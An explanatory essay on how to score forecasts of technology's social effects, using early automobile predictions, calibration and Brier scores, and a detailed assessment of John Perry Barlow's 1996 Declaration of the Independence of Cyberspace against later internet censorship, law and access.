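# Why expert forecasts of technology's social effects have a poor record: the 1996 Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace and the case of AI

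## What is a forecast of a technology's social effects, and how can it be scored?

Engineers, company heads, government planners and journalists forecast what new technologies will be able to do, who will use them and how they will change the way people live. Their forecasts of social effects have a poor reputation. Among the best-known examples is John Perry Barlow's 1996 Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace, in which he told governments that they had no authority over the internet. People now doubt predictions about what artificial intelligence will do to jobs and politics in the same way. Whether such forecasts deserve their reputation depends on what counts as a forecast and how it is scored.

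### Capability, adoption and effect

A *capability forecast* is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, or what it will cost, by a given date. An *adoption forecast* is a prediction of how its use will spread. An *effect forecast* is a prediction of how it will change work, politics, law, habits or other parts of social life. People made all three kinds of forecast about the early motor car.

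Thomas Edison predicted in a November 1895 interview with the New York World, reprinted by the blog Just A Car Guy (2026), that within ten years a horseless vehicle would cost no more than a wagon and two horses did then. This was a capability forecast with a price and a date, and it came roughly true for the cheapest cars. James Flink's *The Car Culture* (2010), a history of the American automobile, gives $650 as the price of the Oldsmobile that went on sale in 1901, and quotes a trade journal that in 1903 put a good horse and buggy at about $400. With a second horse added, the difference is small. But members of the main manufacturers' association still charged $1,784 for an average car in 1905, so a stricter judge could mark Edison wrong.

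Colonel Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, made an adoption forecast in late 1900, predicting that within ten years the country's large cities would have more automobiles than they currently had horses. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution* (2024) puts the number of horses in American cities at about that time between 3 and 3.5 million. FHWA's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), the US highway agency's statistical handbook, lists 0.47 million registered vehicles in the entire country for 1910, or about one for every seven city horses. Pope spoke only of large cities, so the two counts don't match exactly, but he was almost certainly several years early. The Literary Digest erred in the other direction in 1899, when it declared that the car would never be as common as the bicycle. The country then had 4,000 cars and 10 million bicycles, according to True West,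 the magazine that quotes the line, and car registrations reached 10 million in 1921.

The forecasts of the car's social effects were the most hopeful. A writer in Scientific American argued in 1896 that traffic would flow better once cities tore up the streetcar rails and let motor vehicles overtake one another. Another, in 1899, predicted streets "clean, dustless and odorless" and an end to much of the nervous strain of city life. Some of this happened. American Heritage credits the car with cleaner streets, fewer flies, cheaper haulage and, at first, faster traffic, but cars later caused smog. In the 1970s, the magazine's writer thought it impossible to say flatly whether the car's pollution was worse than the horse's, because cities had changed so much.

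Both Scientific American forecasts depended on adoption. The streets would be clean only if nearly everyone gave up horses. The largest errors were omissions. Flink writes that nobody at the time foresaw that exhaust would become a more dangerous pollutant than manure, or that mass car ownership would cost more per head than any trolley and railroad system. A tally of right and wrong forecasts of effects leaves out the effects no one predicted, so it tends to make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

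### Measures of accuracy

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it refers to. Edison and Pope both chose ten years. The Literary Digest's "never" has no horizon, so events could prove it wrong but could not confirm it by any particular date.

The simplest measure of accuracy is the *hit rate*, the share of predictions that came true. It can mislead on its own. Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts in the 1880s and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% were accurate. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he would have been right 98.2% of the time by forecasting "no tornadoes" every time. That simple alternative is a *baseline*, the prediction a forecast has to beat. For a technology, the baseline is usually "no change" or "the trend continues".

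The choice of baseline matters as much as having one. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" never warns anybody, whereas Finley issued 100 warnings. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, compares his forecasts with random chance instead and finds a 36% improvement. So he had some skill, but his own headline figure was the wrong way to show it.

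A hit rate also treats each prediction as a flat yes or no. When forecasters give probabilities, one can check their *calibration*, the match between those probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they call 80% likely happen. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Javier Prieto (2022) examined 743 predictions that staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had made about their grants and later scored. Calibration was reasonable over most of the range. But events that staff had called at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such predictions.

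Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Prieto gives the example of a person who assigns a 50% chance that each randomly chosen stock will rise over the next month. In a flat market, that person is perfectly calibrated and makes no money.

The *Brier score* captures both things, calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Write the stated probability *p* as a number between 0 and 1, and let the outcome *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then square the gap and average over all *n* forecasts:

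Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast whether a city will close its centre to cars by 2030, and the city doesn't. The one who gave the closure a 90% chance scores 0.9² = 0.81, the one who said 60% scores 0.36, and the one who said 50% scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
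| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline. Suppose two people each make ten predictions and get six right. If the first said 90% every time, the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the baseline. If the second said 60% every time, the score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, which is slightly better. Someone who always says 90% beats the baseline only if more than seven predictions in ten come true. The Open Philanthropy staff averaged 0.217, which Prieto called "rather modest".

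### Why most old forecasts resist scoring

Prieto's data exist because his colleagues wrote down a probability and a deadline, which older forecasters rarely did. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been, and concluded that he could learn little from past exercises.

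Much of the difficulty in scoring forecasts comes from their wording. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55 percent, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, can be checked against a population count for 2000. A 1964 forecast that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use for information retrieval between 1971 and 1991 is harder to score, because "wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of people. What became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on which number is meant. The 1980 forecaster had the advantage of predicting something that governments already counted. People who predict a new technology's effects often have to describe things that don't yet have a settled name, let alone a statistic.

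Forecasters can get around vague wording by naming a panel of judges in advance and forecasting their verdict. Muehlhauser thinks this is often too expensive, and it makes every forecast partly a forecast about the judges.

Even a precise forecast may lack data to check it against. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that differed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

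Scoring a forecast also requires knowing how confident the forecaster was. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance and a bad one if they gave each 90%, but most long-range forecasters gave no number. Words are less precise than numbers and can be misread. Muehlhauser's notes, which Open Philanthropy published with the review, include an example from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on forecasting. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. Kennedy took this as encouragement, but the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

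Old forecasts also usually lack a baseline for judging how hard they were, such as a poll of educated people from the time or a straight-line projection of the existing data. Without one, a forecaster can score well by predicting that the world's population will still exceed 5 billion in ten years. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that in many forecasting exercises no one had planned to check the results. As far as he could tell, the people who sponsored or wrote even the most prominent forecasts never checked them.

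Scoring can also go wrong. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new evaluation of old long-range forecasts, and the evaluators read every prediction as a claim about when something would *first* happen. One 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The evaluators marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

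The 1899 prediction of calm, odourless streets fails nearly all of these tests. It has no date or probability, and nobody was measuring the "nervousness" that cars would remove, so although historians argue about the prediction, they cannot give it a Brier score.

### Lists of famous failures

Because so few forecasts can be scored, people tend to argue from anecdote. Muehlhauser noticed that writers list a few prescient predictions if they think long-range forecasting is possible, and a few badly wrong ones if they think it is impossible. Lists of wrong predictions are more popular. Scientific American once published a typical one, in which Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that the world had a market for "maybe five computers".

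Watson probably never said this. Freakonomics cites the Yale Book of Quotations, in which an IBM source traces the line to a 1953 stockholders' meeting. Watson told the meeting that the company had expected five orders for one machine, the IBM 701, and had come home with 18. That forecast was too low by a factor of more than three, but it covered only one product on one sales trip. Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake* collects other well-known failed predictions that turn out to be misleading, out of context or invented.

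A deeper problem with genuine quotations is that the compiler picked them because they failed. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show how much selecting cases by outcome can distort a comparison of forecasters. The simulation generated 10,000 outcomes from a partly predictable process. One simulated forecaster used everything that could be known in advance. Another, the "extremist", used the same knowledge but added a large constant to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the first had an average error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the ranking reversed, with average errors of 1.35 for the first forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist.

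People who compile famous failed forecasts select cases in the same way. They choose technologies that changed the world a great deal, such as the telephone, the computer and the car, so the cautious forecasters look foolish. Forecasters who promised a revolution from a gadget that then vanished are missing because few readers remember the gadget.

Lists of impressive correct forecasts have the same problem. Using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. People who overreact to weak signals predict them more often and are occasionally right. Fang warned in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*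 that we may end up giving forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks".

The choice of which forecasts to quote can even reverse the apparent direction of the error. Flink found that by 1903 it was commonplace to believe the car would soon replace the horse, although quotations like the Literary Digest's suggest that people around 1900 scoffed at the car. People were mostly wrong about the consequences of that change.

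A fairer test picks forecasters for some reason other than their results. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. He had a research firm score the predictions in their non-fiction. The scorers also graded each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something with no trend behind it. A hit rate means little without such a grade, because it depends on how bold the predictions were. One of Heinlein's correct predictions, for example, was that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky mentions two other reviews of past forecasts, which found 76% and 37% of them accurate, but says he finds those figures hard to interpret without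 a sense of how difficult the predictions were.

Readers today already know how the predictions in Barlow's Declaration turned out. This one text can illustrate how a forecast of social effects goes wrong, but we can't tell from it how often such forecasts fail.

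## What did the 1996 Declaration say, and was it a forecast?

John Perry Barlow wrote "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" on the evening of 8 February 1996 in Davos, Switzerland, where business and political leaders meet each winter for the World Economic Forum. That day, President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which mainly deregulated the American telephone industry. One part, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to publish "indecent" or "obscene" content online.

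### How Barlow came to write it

Barlow already had a deadline that night. The journalist Spencer Reiss had commissioned a piece from him for *24 Hours in Cyberspace*, a Kodak-sponsored project to record online life, according to Andrew Keen's *John Perry Barlow and the struggle for the independence of cyberspace* in Engelsberg Ideas. In an account published by the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2016), Barlow recalled writing the Declaration between dances and glasses of champagne. He was angry at the new law and at the "bland assertions" he had heard in Davos about controlling the internet. Mike Nelson, the Clinton administration's main official on internet matters, helped him with the text. The project's editors found it too controversial for their book.

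The next day Barlow emailed the declaration to his friends. In the covering note in *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration*, Barlow (1996) complained that the law would fine people $250,000 for saying online what he had heard senators say in their own cafeteria. He had decided to "dump some tea in the virtual harbor". He asked his friends to pass the text on as widely as possible, without his name if they liked.

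Barlow later remembered sending the text to about 600 people and seeing it on at least 10,000 websites within a month. Keen says it went to 1,000 friends and was on 5,000 sites by May 1996 and 40,000 by the end of the year. In *John Perry Barlow Declaration for Defendants*, a sworn statement for a file-sharing lawsuit, Barlow (2002) put the number of sites above 20,000. His 10,000 in March doesn't fit with Keen's 5,000 in May, and neither man explains how the sites were counted. By any of these figures, the text spread very widely for an internet that had about 16 million users at the start of the year, by Keen's estimate.

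### What Barlow knew at first hand

Barlow (1947–2018) ran a cattle ranch in Wyoming for almost two decades and wrote lyrics for the rock band the Grateful Dead from 1971 to 1995. He was neither an engineer nor a lawyer. In 1986 he joined the WELL, an early online community popular with the band's fans. In 1990, after government raids on small online services, he co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. He had therefore seen officials misunderstand an online community. In his 2002 statement to the court, he said that the more people traded copies of his works, the more his career benefited.

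Some powerful people wanted to hear from Barlow. In December 1992 he addressed a national security conference outside Washington, with many CIA, NSA and FBI staff in the audience, according to Streeter's *Moment of Wired* (2022). He played down his standing at Davos, however. The World Economic Forum first discussed the internet in 1996, and he thought the organisers had invited people like him mostly as curiosities: "Dancing bears would have been cheaper". He recalled that few of the powerful men there had ever been online, because they had "secretaries who typed". He added that he wrote the Declaration on his own authority and represented only himself.

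Barlow knew far more about life online than most of the people he was addressing. But his experience came from a small and unusual group of early users, and his predictions covered everyone who would later go online.

### Moral claims, descriptions and predictions

The Declaration is about 850 words long and imitates Thomas Jefferson's style. Judging it as a forecast requires separating its predictions from the rest of the text.

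In *Against Cyberanarchy*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith replied to people who thought cyberspace lay beyond the reach of national law. He separated their descriptive claims, that governments *could not* regulate it, from their normative claims, that governments *should not*. In his example, a Seattle company sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* as a digital book to a customer in Singapore, whose email address gives no hint of where he lives. Goldsmith supposes that Singapore bans the novel as pornography. Evidence can settle whether Singapore has a practical way to enforce its ban, but it is a moral question whether punishing the company would be unfair, since it couldn't know it was selling into Singapore. A person can believe that the ban is unenforceable without believing that the punishment would be unfair, and vice versa.

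One of Barlow's moral claims was that governments have "no moral right to rule us". He argued, as Jefferson had, that governments draw their just powers from the consent of the governed, and he added that the people of cyberspace had never consented. Events after 1996 could not prove this claim right or wrong.

Other sentences describe the world of 1996. Barlow told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear", that many of the problems they complained of didn't exist, and that unwritten codes already kept better order online than laws could. Readers could check some of this immediately, and people on his own side disagreed with it. Cindy Cohn, an EFF lawyer who worked with him for decades, called his assertions "factually wrong" in *Inventing the Future* (2019), because governments could obviously hold people to account for what they did online "as long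 as their feet touched down" in some jurisdiction. Barlow partly conceded this in the Declaration by accepting governments' "rule over our bodies". He also wrote that spreading ideas no longer required factories. Virginia Postrel, in Reason's *Their Own Worst Enemies*, called that "silly", because the network depends on cables, satellites and a great deal of metal and plastic. Barlow said in a 2016 interview, quoted in *More than just a bit over the top* (2016), that he should have made it clearer that he knew cyberspace was not removed from the physical world.

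The best-known line, "You have no sovereignty where we gather", could belong to either group, because it might mean that governments had no right to rule the internet or that they had no power to. It is in the present tense, although people often quote it as Barlow's failed prediction.

The predictions come later in the text. Some use "will", and others begin "We are creating a world". Barlow also hoped that the new civilisation might be "more humane and fair" than the old one, but it would be unfair to count such hopes as forecasts.

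### Six predictions

The text contains at least six claims about the future that evidence could count against:

| Prediction | Barlow's wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States' controls at the borders of the internet will soon fail | They may work "for a small time, but they will not work" once digital media are everywhere | A state still filters the network effectively decades later |
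| 2. Existing legal ideas of property, identity and expression will have no hold online | They "do not apply to us" | Courts routinely apply them to what people do online |
| 3. Anyone, anywhere will be able to speak freely | "without fear of being coerced into silence or conformity" | States, companies or mobs silence people for what they post |
| 4. Everyone will be able to enter on equal terms | "without privilege or prejudice" | Wealth, race or birth still shapes who gets online and how others treat them there |
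| 5. Order will grow out of shared ethics | "our governance will emerge" | Users depend on states or companies to settle disputes and punish wrongdoing |
| 6. Free copying will defeat the ownership of ideas | Works can be "reproduced and distributed infinitely at no cost" | Copyright owners can still charge for their work and stop most copying |

The second and sixth entries need some defence as forecasts, because Barlow wrote them in the present tense. He declared cyberspace "naturally independent", and independence that comes from the nature of a medium should last as long as the medium does. He also called the information industries "increasingly obsolete" and accused them of trying to perpetuate themselves through new laws, which implies that the laws would fail.

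Two of the predictions combine different kinds of forecast. The first is that digital media will soon blanket the world and that border controls will therefore stop working. The adoption forecast could come true without the effect on border controls. The sixth rests on a claim about capability, that copying costs nothing, which was already close to true in 1996. The uncertain part was what cheap copying would do to copyright.

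None of the six predictions has a date. Barlow came closest in the first, with "a small time", which could mean two years or twenty. Several also have no threshold for deciding whether they came true. If "anyone, anywhere" in the third prediction means every person on earth, a single jailed blogger refutes it. If it means only that far more people will be able to speak to the public than newspapers and television ever allowed, it could come true while many governments still jailed bloggers. A fair scorer would choose a reading before looking at the results and say which one.

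Goldsmith pointed out that the telegraph, telephone, radio, television and satellite had each made communication much faster and cheaper, and that each had led to changes in regulation. Someone in 1996 with no special knowledge of the internet could therefore have predicted that governments would again adapt their laws to a new medium. Against that baseline, Barlow's first, second and fifth predictions are bold forecasts, because in each he claimed that governments would fail this time.

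### Was it a forecast?

Cohn thinks that critics who grade the Declaration as a forecast have misunderstood it. Barlow, she writes, "wasn't trying to predict the future; he was trying to invent it". She quotes his 2015 letter to the Washington Post, in which he said he had known all along that he and his friends were building a total surveillance system. But he wrote that "a good way to invent the future is to predict it" and added, "So I predicted Utopia", hoping to give liberty a head start. On this account he published the opposite of what he feared, and the Declaration would be weak evidence of his judgment as a forecaster.

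The covering email supports part of this. In it Barlow called the text one of "many means" of resisting the new law, so he certainly meant to stir people up. But he wrote the letter about surveillance nineteen years later, after Edward Snowden had exposed the NSA's programmes, and it presents his earlier self favourably.

Other evidence suggests that Barlow believed much of what he wrote. In a 1996 interview, reprinted in *John Perry Barlow (1947-2018)* (Dyson, 2018), he called cyberspace "naturally anti-sovereign" and said that governments were trying to run it "using tools that they don't possess". Ten years later, in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he described the Declaration as a manifesto, but also wrote that "the predictions I made in 1996" would seem more accurate in another ten years. In 2016 he admitted that it had been naïve to think the Russian mob would respect a system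 based on consensus, which implies that he had once expected it to. He probably believed that states lacked the power to control the internet, hoped that the rest of the Declaration would come true, and exaggerated both.

Barlow made plainer forecasts in a 1994 essay on copyright for Wired magazine, which included several "flat statements" that he believed would not "look too silly in 50 years". One, now in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, was that most human exchange would become virtual. James Boyle (2019), in *The Past and Future of the Internet*, notes others from the essay, including that encryption would become central to the economy and that creative people would struggle to get paid. These forecasts have a rough horizon of 2044, whereas the Declaration gives no dates or probabilities.

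Many readers have treated the Declaration as a forecast all the same. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former board member of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, writes in CircleID's *25 Years of John Barlow's Declaration of Independence in Cyberspace* (2021) that Barlow "predicted" a cyber world without governments. *A Symposium for John Perry Barlow* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the sentence about free expression a "painfully wrong prediction". Kleinwächter, however, doubts that we should be asking whether Barlow was right or wrong, and is more interested in the process that the Declaration set off.

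A forecast that persuades people can change the outcome, which makes it hard to score. Cohn suggests that Barlow's vision, along with good legal strategy, arguably helped lead the Supreme Court to give online speech strong protection in 1997, when it struck down the indecency rules. If she is right, Barlow helped bring about any success his third prediction had. Keen thinks the courts would have overturned the rules anyway. We can't observe what would have happened without the Declaration, so the size of its influence remains a guess.

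Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the accuracy of Barlow's six predictions from the quality of his judgment. Scoring the predictions is fair because they can turn out true or false whatever his motives. Using the score to grade his judgment is much less fair, since he had reasons to overstate and never said how sure he was.

Whether Barlow was an expert is also a matter of degree, and he is best described as a well-informed advocate. Elon University's entry for a 1995 debate in Harper's Magazine describes him as one of "four experts" on the social impact of computing. He had done no research on law or society, but neither had many other people whose forecasts about the internet reached a large audience.

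### What one case can show

If Barlow's predictions failed, that would show that close experience of a technology is not enough to make someone a good judge of its effects. We could also look for the assumption that misled him, which is hard to do with a one-line forecast.

The six predictions are not independent, so they don't give even a rough failure rate. At least four of them depend on Barlow's reasoning that people online "have no bodies", so nobody could impose order on them by force. These four are that border controls will fail, that existing law will stop working online, that people will speak without fear, and that order will have to come from shared ethics. If that reasoning was mistaken, it undermines all four, and scoring them as four separate errors would count the same mistake four times.

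Barlow was also not a typical expert. A campaigner's forecasts are likely to err towards what he is campaigning for, while a civil servant or a telephone company might err the other way. But others shared his idea. Salon's *Independence Daze* (August 1996) says people had "kicked around" the notion of the internet as a quasi-sovereign place ever since they noticed how well the network's structure resisted control by any one state. The Declaration is good evidence of what that group believed, because so many of them copied it onto their websites.

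## Which of the Declaration's predictions came true?

None of Barlow's six predictions came true as he worded it, but most came true in part. Because he set no dates or thresholds, it seems fairest to read him generously, taking "a small time" to mean up to twenty years and "anyone, anywhere" to mean most people in most countries.

### Border controls

Barlow wrote that China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States were putting up "guard posts" against the internet. He expected the posts to fail once digital media covered the world. Digital media did spread worldwide, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025, more than 350 times the figure for early 1996. But states control the network far more than they did in 1996.

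China does much of its filtering where its networks connect to the rest of the world. To open a website, a browser first looks up the site's numeric address in a kind of directory, the Domain Name System. Chinese machines at or near the border gateways inspect these lookups. When a name matches a forbidden pattern, they send back a false address, so the browser doesn't reach the site. According to *Mind the IP Gap* (2025), a study of this kind of blocking, researchers had documented the false addresses as early as 2002. China also blocks traffic to banned numeric addresses. Inside the country, software and human censors delete forbidden posts, and the police arrest some of the people who write them.

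France had no such system in 2000, so it acted against a company. That April LICRA, a French anti-racist group, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could reach auctions of Nazi objects on Yahoo's American site, which French law forbade. According to *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), a later ruling by the US Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, Yahoo objected that no technical solution would let it comply fully. The French judge asked three experts, who found that about 70% of Yahoo's users in France could be identified by location, and that Yahoo was already identifying them this way to show them advertisements in French. Two of the experts thought that asking the auction site's other visitors for their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90%, but the third doubted that enough people would answer honestly. In November 2000 the court gave Yahoo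 three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay after that.

Early in 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions. Goldsmith and a fellow law professor, Tim Wu, treat this as a surrender to a court that could have seized Yahoo's French assets. Yahoo told the American courts that it had changed its policy for reasons unrelated to the French ruling, and the French court never imposed the penalty. An American judge also found *Mein Kampf* and swastika-bearing coins still on sale after the change. The case is weaker evidence of state power than its fame suggests, though the timing makes Yahoo's account hard to believe. The experts' finding matters more than Yahoo's motive. Barlow had described the internet as "everywhere and nowhere", but within five years advertisers had a commercial reason to locate its users.

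*Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) used this case and eight others to argue that governments can enforce their laws online by giving orders to *intermediaries*. A government can't easily punish a website on the far side of the world, but its citizens need an internet provider, a search engine and perhaps a credit card company to use that website. These intermediaries have offices, staff and bank accounts that the government can reach. The book also describes Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea that tried in 1999 to become a haven for companies escaping regulation. It failed partly because other firms would not work with companies based there. Goldsmith and Wu concluded that physical coercion by governments "remains far more important than anyone expected".

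Later governments have used the same method on a larger scale. India and Russia send blocking orders to internet providers, which carry them out in different ways and with gaps. According to Vesteinsson (2026), in *Freedom on the Net 2026*, the annual report of the American democracy group Freedom House, Kyrgyzstan nationalised a telecoms company called ElKat in July 2025 and ordered every other provider to send its international traffic through it. Its president thereby created a single choke point, which the country had lacked. In February 2026 Russia passed a law that lets the security service shut down the internet once the president issues a decree.

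People can get around many of these controls, but a control can still work when many people evade it. Goldsmith, writing in the Financial Times about the French ruling, pointed out that no border control is perfect and that it "need not be perfect to achieve the desired regulatory effect". In *Enforcing Law Online*, a review of Goldsmith and Wu's book, Kerr (2007) thought that censorship was an exception, because China's censors would fail if millions of people could ignore them, whereas copyright survives a lot of infringement.

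A field experiment suggests that censorship can tolerate more leaks than Kerr assumed. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to keep the ordinary censored internet or to receive free tools for bypassing the censorship for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information. Some students with the tools also got four months of encouragement to visit blocked Western news sites, and they continued to read more of this news after the encouragement stopped. They also became more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving China, according to the American Economic Association's summary. So a filter that people can bypass works as long as most of them don't try, but it could stop working quickly if something gave them a reason to.

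Governments switch the network off when filtering isn't enough. *When repression meets resistance* (2026), by the digital-rights group Access Now, counts 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. It attributes 95 of them to Myanmar and 65 to India. Blocking one messaging app and blacking out a whole country each count as one shutdown, and the total may be rising partly because volunteers are getting better at spotting shutdowns. Access Now has catalogued 20 shutdowns by the Russian authorities but thinks the real number of disruptions is in the hundreds or thousands.

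Freedom House's staff and advisers score each country's internet freedom out of 100, using 21 questions about access, censorship and users' rights. In the 2026 edition, conditions worsened in 16 countries and improved in 8, the sixteenth yearly decline in a row. Money was short, so that edition covered only 38 countries, and Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that Freedom House consulted outside experts on only some of them. But the 2025 edition, *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Freedom House, 2025), covered 72 countries and also found more declines than improvements, with 27 countries getting worse and 17 improving.

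Radio Farda (2026), a Persian-language broadcaster, reported that Iran's score fell furthest in 2026, from 13 points to 9. Its government imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days in January, during mass protests, and another for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February. The shutdowns partly support Barlow. A government with a fully effective filter would not need to cut off its own banks and businesses, so Iran's leaders evidently thought their filters would not hold. Barlow predicted that governments' guard posts would fail, but he did not foresee that a government might respond by shutting off the internet.

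His prediction is false. The wide spread of digital media, which he thought would defeat the controls, gave governments more reason to impose them.

### Existing law

Barlow told governments that their legal concepts of "property, expression, identity, movement, and context" did not apply online. Courts began applying them almost at once. In October 2000 the Wall Street Journal's website carried a story linking an Australian businessman, Joseph Gutnick, to a convicted money launderer. Gutnick sued in Australia, where libel law is broader than in the United States. The newspaper's owner, Dow Jones, argued that its servers were in the United States. The Australian High Court ruled that defamation happens where somebody downloads the words. Dow Jones paid AU$180,000 in damages and another AU$400,000 to settle, according to Kerr.

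Barlow's side won its biggest victory through existing law. In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules and gave the internet the highest level of protection under the First Amendment, the clause of the US Constitution that protects free speech. That ruling would have been meaningless if, as the Declaration claimed, old legal ideas of expression did not apply online. The indecency rules were also the "guard post" on Barlow's list whose fall is easiest to date. Barlow had expected technology to defeat such controls, but these rules fell because judges found them unconstitutional.

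Governments took longer to tie online identities to real people. China has required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012. Democracies have lately moved towards identity checks too, mainly to protect children. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. In April 2026 Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would keep children under 15 off social media by making everyone sign up through the government's identity portal, which would tie each account to a real name. The bill had not taken full effect by the end of May.

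Kerr mainly objected that Goldsmith and Wu never explained in general when law works online and when it fails. He also thought they had chosen their examples selectively, since several involved companies, which are easy to find and have something to lose. He offered nine counterexamples. American prosecutors charged only about 100 people a year with computer hacking. The Filipino author of the "Love Bug" virus, which did billions of dollars of damage in 2000, was never extradited because his country had no computer crime law. About two-thirds of all email was spam, and Russian criminals attacked foreign computers without being punished. Kerr concluded that law works online when it targets businesses, needs only modest compliance and doesn't cost too much to enforce, and that the advantage can shift between enforcers and lawbreakers as both improve their technology.

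Kerr's list dates from 2007, but his point about the choice of examples still holds, because a collection of successful lawsuits can't show how often law fails. His cases mostly concern weak enforcement, though, and laws against burglary or tax evasion can also be weakly enforced. Barlow made the stronger claim that legal concepts themselves did not apply, which is false.

### Speaking without fear

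Barlow's prediction that anyone, anywhere could speak without fear is far from true as worded. Only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free, Hendrix and Jahangir report. That share may be a little low, because the 2026 edition of the index leaves out 34 countries that the previous one covered. During the January 2026 protests, the Iranian authorities imprisoned about 50,000 people, some of whom had only posted messages online, according to Vesteinsson. In San Luis Potosí, Mexico, police arrested two online journalists in May 2026 under a law against AI impersonation, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption.

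The United States is still rated free, with a score of 73, but police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme that made light of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some coercion also comes from people outside government. In December 2025, mobs burned down the offices of Bangladesh's two leading independent newspapers after rumours spread online that the papers were pro-Indian.

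The looser reading, that far more people would be able to address the public, came true. In *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, Khoo (2026) severely criticizes what the internet has become, but grants that the early web gave billions of people new freedom to communicate and that unknown people without institutional backing gathered audiences of millions. The 1997 ruling protected that freedom in the United States, where many of the largest platforms developed.

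Encryption and tools for bypassing censorship have also lasted longer than many governments wanted. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, still let many people past national filters. During the internet blackout around Tanzania's October 2025 election, activists got evidence of police killings out in small batches, and human-rights investigators could later use it.

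These tools protect their users less than Barlow hoped, because even when encryption hides what people say, a government can make it dangerous to be caught using such tools. In March 2026 Russia reportedly told internet providers to bar people using VPNs, and researchers soon found that many mainstream Russian services were checking visitors for signs of VPN use. Iran jammed the satellite service Starlink, and a man accused of owning a terminal died after a violent arrest.

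### Entry on equal terms

Barlow described a world that everyone could enter on the same terms, whatever their race, wealth, military strength or family background. The internet of 1996 was far from that, but access has widened greatly since. According to Kerr, Americans made up about 90% of the world's internet users in 1985 and about 17% in 2005.

Internet access still depends heavily on income. According to the ITU's 2025 estimates, 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. In Iran, access also depends on a user's standing with the government. From May 2026, telecoms companies there sold "Internet Pro" packages with access to the global network at five times the normal price, on condition that customers accept surveillance, while most people remained cut off. These cases contradict the Declaration's prediction that everyone could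 enter cyberspace regardless of economic power or military force.

Prejudice also persisted online. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 41% of American adults said they had experienced online harassment. Among those who had, about half of Black adults thought they had been targeted because of their race, compared with 17% of white adults. Barlow assumed that people could not be judged by bodies no one could see. That was a reasonable guess when people used invented names in text-only forums, but they later began sharing photographs, video and their real names, partly by choice.

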